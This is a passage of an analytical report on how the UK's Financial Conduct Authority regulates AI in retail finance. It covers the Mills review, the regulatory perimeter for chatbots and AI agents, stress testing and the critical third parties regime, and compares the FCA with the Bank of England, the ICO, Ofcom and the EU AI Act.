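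The 20% figure probably overstates current demand. Respondents were reacting to a description of a product most had never used. Only 13% of the same sample would give an AI tool real-time access to their financial information, which an agent would almost certainly need to manage their savings. Another 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services. In the focus groups, one person wondered whether customers would be protected if an AI made an expensive mistake, or would turn out to have signed a "secret waiver".

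Mills was also not fully independent. He had helped build the Consumer Duty, and the review's opening paper, the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), described recommending major changes to regulation or law as premature. His conclusion that the Duty remains sound therefore carries limited weight as an outside assessment, but his criticism of the perimeter carries more weight because it went against his starting position.

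He found that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules work well while AI makes recommendations and a person decides, but that the perimeter is already under strain at that stage. He recommended that the FCA complete its perimeter review within three to six months. In the longer term, he wanted it to seek new powers from the government, including direct use of the Designated Activities Regime. Under this regime, the Treasury can bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to be fully authorised.

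### Reactions from firms, critics and peers

Sanders (2026) reported in *‘An essential guiding light for firms’* that financial companies broadly welcomed the review, though some stressed that regulators and firms had to stay aligned. Matthew Gregory, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, told International Adviser that the review called for urgent work on the regulatory perimeter and could have significant implications for all of retail finance.

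Most of the regulated firms that responded to Mills were worried about unequal competition. They said the rules stop them from giving the kind of personal help that a chatbot gives freely. TheCityUK's call for "same service, same regulation" reflects the same concern.

Consumer groups and firms seem to agree here, but the government could equalise the rules either by holding chatbot companies to stricter standards or by relaxing the standards for banks and advisers. Mills left room for some relaxation, suggesting that the FCA could rethink its targeted support rules if AI becomes more reliable. Those rules let firms make recommendations to groups of similar customers but not to individuals. Changing them might help many people who cannot afford an adviser, but it would not help the office manager in Leeds get her money back from a chatbot company.

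Omar Salem had earlier criticised the FCA for shifting the burden to firms. In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, Salem (2026) described the review as a belated move away from a hands-off approach to AI agents. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, by contrast, said that the recommendations built on work already under way and that relying on existing rules had been critical to keeping pace with the technology.

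The timing partly supports both. The FCA published the review's terms a week after the Treasury Committee accused regulators of waiting to see what happened, which made it look like a response. But Mills wrote that he had started work in late 2025, before the committee reported.

Members of the House of Lords then challenged the FCA over whether it should bring platforms such as ChatGPT within its remit, according to Hughes (2026) in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*. Eight days later, on 10 September, the FCA was considering a review of whether its perimeter needed to expand, Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*. Mills had called for such a review two months earlier.

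Peers were also dissatisfied with the FCA's work outside AI. McGee (2026) reports in *House of Lords criticises the FCA, saying it ‘must go further’* that the Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee finished an inquiry into travel and home insurance in October and said that the FCA "must go further".

The FCA does not appear to have published any findings on the perimeter by early December 2026, though Mills's timetable runs until early January 2027.

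### Why the FCA will not ask for new laws

The FCA has so far responded within its current powers. Rusu set out its response to the review in her October 2026 speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. EconoTimes reported that the regulator was taking six of the seven recommendations into its existing work. Rusu asked the providers of general-purpose AI tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, without setting a deadline. She also wanted major incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses.

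Three days later, Sara Woodroffe said that the FCA would not press for legislative change. She told Professional Adviser that this was "the appropriate proportionate response".

There is a reasonable case for caution. If the government made every chatbot company get authorisation before its product could discuss pensions, some companies would probably block the subject, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose an often useful source of help. Mills also thought the FCA could make the boundary clearer through guidance, without new legislation.

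But disclaimers would solve only part of the problem. A clear warning might have told the office manager that she had no access to the ombudsman, but it would not have given her that access. The FCA can also only ask these companies for disclaimers and has little power to insist, because it says they are outside its remit.

Woodroffe's statement is also hard to reconcile with the perimeter review. Mills wanted the FCA to gather evidence and then choose between amending its guidance, recommending changes to the government and leaving things as they are. The Treasury sets the perimeter, so moving it would need government action. In October, the FCA ruled out a push for legislation, and so appeared to reject the second option before publishing any evidence. It could still change its mind. Its November warning that some AI agents may need authorisation shows that it is prepared to apply the existing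 boundary to technology companies.

### The FCA's own use of AI

Mills wanted the FCA to use much more AI itself. At present its supervisors mostly examine one firm at a time. He proposed a system that would monitor data from many firms almost continuously and flag problems that no single firm could see, such as several lenders using the same model and turning away the same kind of customer. Human supervisors would still decide whether to act.

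Software could help find unfair prices that customers cannot detect, because it could compare thousands of quotes across areas even when nobody has complained. Firms would have to supply detailed and reliable data, which would add to their costs. The software could also make mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged a small lender, an investigation could seriously damage the business.

Mills wrote that the FCA's own AI has to meet the same expectations as firms' AI, including explainability, an auditable record, and human oversight. The FCA's contract with Palantir, a US data-analysis company, has drawn questions from MPs and journalists. The FCA tells firms that they remain responsible for AI services they buy. By the same standard, it should be able to show who can see the data that Palantir's software handles, how FCA staff check the results, and how it would keep working if it had to stop using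 Palantir.

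## How the FCA compares with other regulators

The FCA's approach partly reflects government policy. In March 2023 the government decided against a general AI law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own sectors. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, noted in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that regulators had no legal duty to take the principles into account. Some of the faults critics find in the FCA could therefore be faults of UK policy, in which case other British regulators should share them.

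Three of those regulators also deal with AI in finance: the Bank of England, with its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. The European Union, by contrast, has passed a law specifically on AI.

| | AI-specific rules or guidance | Powers | Testing or monitoring | Redress for individuals |
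|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | No rules; examples of good and poor practice | Can fine firms and make them compensate customers | AI Lab; joint survey with the Bank | Free ombudsman, if the firm is authorised |
| Bank of England and PRA | No rules; model risk principles that take account of AI | Can fine banks and insurers and restrict their business | Stress tests; joint survey with the FCA | None |
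| ICO | Guidance, with a statutory code planned | Can fine up to 4% of global turnover | Audits and investigations | Looks into complaints, but only a court can award compensation |
| Ofcom | Government plans to put AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act | Can fine up to 10% of global revenue | Checks companies' risk assessments | Does not settle individual disputes |
| EU AI Act | Detailed duties for credit scoring from December 2027 | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover for most breaches | Developers assess systems before sale and monitor them afterwards | Right to an explanation, but no compensation scheme |

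### The Bank of England's head start on models

The PRA published its model risk management principles for banks in 2023. Model risk is the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Under the principles, a bank should list its models, rank them by how much depends on them, and have each one checked by people who did not build it. A senior manager should be responsible for the whole process. The principles cover every kind of model, but the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI.

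This was practical help with model testing three years before the FCA published its paper on good and poor practice. Both regulators work under the same government policy, so the FCA itself seems responsible for being slower.

The PRA's principles would not have been enough for the FCA's purposes, though. They apply to banks, while the FCA also oversees thousands of brokers, advisers and smaller lenders. They are also mainly meant to keep banks sound. If a bank's model keeps turning down self-employed electricians who would have repaid their loans, the FCA has a strong reason to intervene, but the PRA has little reason to because the lost business does not threaten the bank's survival.

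Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the Treasury Committee's "wait and see" label for the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She described surveys, roundtables with firms, research on market risks and a group of outside experts called the AI Consortium. Most of this is monitoring, which a regulator can do while still waiting to act.

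She had a reasonable argument for patience, because the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though she warned that the risks could grow quickly. This argument is weaker for the FCA, because an unfair model can harm individual customers long before it threatens the system.

### Stress tests for AI

The Treasury Committee criticised the authorities collectively on two matters, one being that nobody had run a stress test specifically for AI. A stress test simulates a crisis to see whether firms would cope. The MPs wanted the Bank and the FCA to test for market shocks caused by AI, such as many trading systems reacting to the same bad news by selling at once.

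The Bank of England leads on stress testing, but the FCA supervises many of the fund managers and trading firms whose reactions would determine how far a shock spread. A realistic test would therefore need both regulators to take part.

By December 2026 the Bank had committed to an AI test, though not the kind the MPs had asked for. Its 2027 cyber and operational stress test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms respond when AI disrupts their services and how they restore those services. The authorities also planned a December exercise to practise handling several AI-related incidents at once.

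A test of market shocks is less certain. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, in which banks, insurers and investment firms work through the same crisis. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussions who said that the Bank had not decided. The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but does not end until 2027. The Bank is also working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI trading agents to find out when they might behave like a herd.

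The Bank had good reasons to start with cyber attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, suggested that the company might have greatly increased cyber risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury jointly told firms in May to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

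Hillier, the committee's chair, said in April that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent". That still seems fair, because a bank could pass the 2027 test by restoring its payment system quickly after an attack, and the regulators would learn little about how its trading models behave in a market crash.

### Who oversees the suppliers

The committee's other joint complaint was about outside suppliers. If a cloud company that serves dozens of banks fails, the banks' customers could all lose access to their accounts at the same time. The Critical Third Parties regime, in force since January 2025, lets financial regulators oversee such companies directly, but it covered none when the MPs reported a year later.

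The Treasury decides which companies the regime covers, after consulting the regulators. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then oversee those companies jointly. The FCA could therefore advise the Treasury to act but could not make the decision itself, and Hillier criticised the Treasury for "apparent inertia".

HM Treasury brought Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle under the regime on 13 July 2026 (*UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026). The committee had asked for designations by the end of the year. Regulators can now make these suppliers rehearse failures, report incidents and assess their own resilience, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026). They can also order a review by an outside expert.

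All four suppliers are cloud and technology companies, and specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. The committee welcomed the designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The Treasury has said it may designate more companies.

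A longer list would make the financial system more resilient, but it would do little for someone unfairly refused a loan by a model, because the regime deals with whether critical services keep running. A lender still has to check for itself that a model it bought treats applicants fairly, which many firms told the FCA they find hard.

### Data protection and online safety

Data protection law, unlike the Consumer Duty, lets the electrician challenge her loan refusal and ask for a person to review it if software alone made the decision.

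The law used to prohibit important decisions made entirely by software, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows many more, provided that firms offer safeguards such as a right to contest the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the same change in an earlier bill, arguing that this right protects people less in practice than a ban.

The ICO plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts have to take such codes into account, so it should carry more legal weight than the FCA's examples of good and poor practice. It could also clarify how much a lender should tell a rejected applicant, which the FCA has left vague. But if the lender broke data protection law and refused to pay compensation, the applicant would have to sue, whereas under the FCA's system they can go to the ombudsman for free.

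Ofcom's oversight may not settle the dispute over general-purpose chatbots, which the FCA says fall outside its perimeter. The government has announced that it will bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, and the FCA welcomed the plan in its reply to the Treasury Committee, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). However, the Act mainly deals with illegal content and the protection of children, so Ofcom would probably not penalise a chatbot for discussing a 58-year-old's pension without first asking about her salary.

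The FCA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which published a paper on agentic AI in March 2026. An AI agent that moves a customer's savings to a new bank uses personal data, chooses between competing products and transfers money, so at least three of the four regulators have an interest in what it does. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, such systems expose gaps that sector-based regulation "was not built to address". These gaps come from dividing AI regulation between sectors, and the FCA cannot close them by itself.

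### What the EU does differently

Besides credit scoring, the EU's AI Act treats software that sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk.

The EU AI Act places some duties on the lender and many on the company that built the model. The developer has to check its training data for bias, document how the system works, and give the lender enough information to use it properly. These duties may be the Act's most useful feature for a small lender trying to get answers from a large supplier. In the UK, the FCA can hold a lender responsible for a loan refusal, but it usually has no power over the company that built the model.

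A British version of the EU AI Act would still leave out some of the problems that critics have raised. The Act's high-risk list excludes car insurance, so it would not cover the postcode pricing that Citizens Advice investigated. The duties for credit scoring also would not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that gives poor pension advice.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed those for credit scoring to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

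Supporters of the FCA's approach can cite the EU's delay as evidence that detailed AI laws are hard to put into practice. The Consumer Duty already applies to lenders' AI. Those who want firmer rules can reply that the EU has only changed the date, partly because the technical standards were not ready. European lenders know roughly what they must do by the end of 2027, while British lenders have no equivalent list.

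Both arguments are fair, but the delay shows only that the EU's timetable was too ambitious. There will be no evidence on whether the EU's duties on lenders improve lending decisions until lenders have worked under them for some time, probably in 2028 or later.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison

The most useful comparison between finance and other sectors comes from 2023, when the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned the law firm AWO to examine three imaginary cases. In the first, an employer used AI to manage shifts. In the second, a lender used AI to analyse a mortgage applicant's biometric data (measurements of their body or behaviour). In the third, a government chatbot advised people claiming benefits.

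AWO asked the same five questions about each case. These are its answers for the workplace and the mortgage:

| | Workplace | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law impose requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium |
| Could the person find out about the harm and prove it? | Low to medium | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good |
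| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical |

The mortgage applicant was better protected on four of the five questions. AWO thought that existing law, including the FCA's rules, might not allow the lender to use the tool as described. It also considered the FCA more effective at preventing harm, because the FCA concentrates on one sector and has strong enforcement powers. Redress was practical because the ombudsman is free to use.

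She would find it harder to discover the harm, because she would struggle to see how the algorithm had reached its decision. Like the drivers who cannot compare their insurance quotes, she might never know that she had grounds to complain to the ombudsman. The FCA does not need new legislation to make lenders and insurers compare results between groups of customers, so it would be responsible if it failed to do so.

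AWO's ratings are lawyers' judgements about imaginary cases, so they measure protection in law rather than in practice. The Institute also published them in the month the Consumer Duty came into force, before anyone had seen how the FCA would use it. Comparisons of regulators' publications are even further from measuring protection. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution*, for example, sets out the positions of the government and the financial regulators on a timeline, which helps firms follow the policy but does not test how well it works.

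The Institute regarded finance as one of the better-regulated sectors. One of its 18 recommendations was for the government to explore creating an AI ombudsman, which Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues* compared to the financial ombudsman.

The Ada Lovelace Institute does not appear to have published a full assessment of the FCA's approach to AI. It came closest in 2024, when it published a case study of UK financial regulation by Fagleman, Griffiths and McAteer, who had called for a precautionary approach the year before. The Institute used this case study, along with studies of medicines and carbon emissions, to argue that governments can give AI regulators powers early and adjust them as evidence comes in (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024).

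Its December 2025 report on advanced AI assistants, *The Regulation of Delegation*, is more pessimistic. AWO again did the legal analysis. The report found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms these assistants could cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). This is a criticism of the law in general. The FCA has since warned that some AI agents may need its authorisation, which would bring their customers closer to the protection AWO found in the mortgage case. For assistants that stay outside the FCA's perimeter, better protection would have to come from the government or another regulator.
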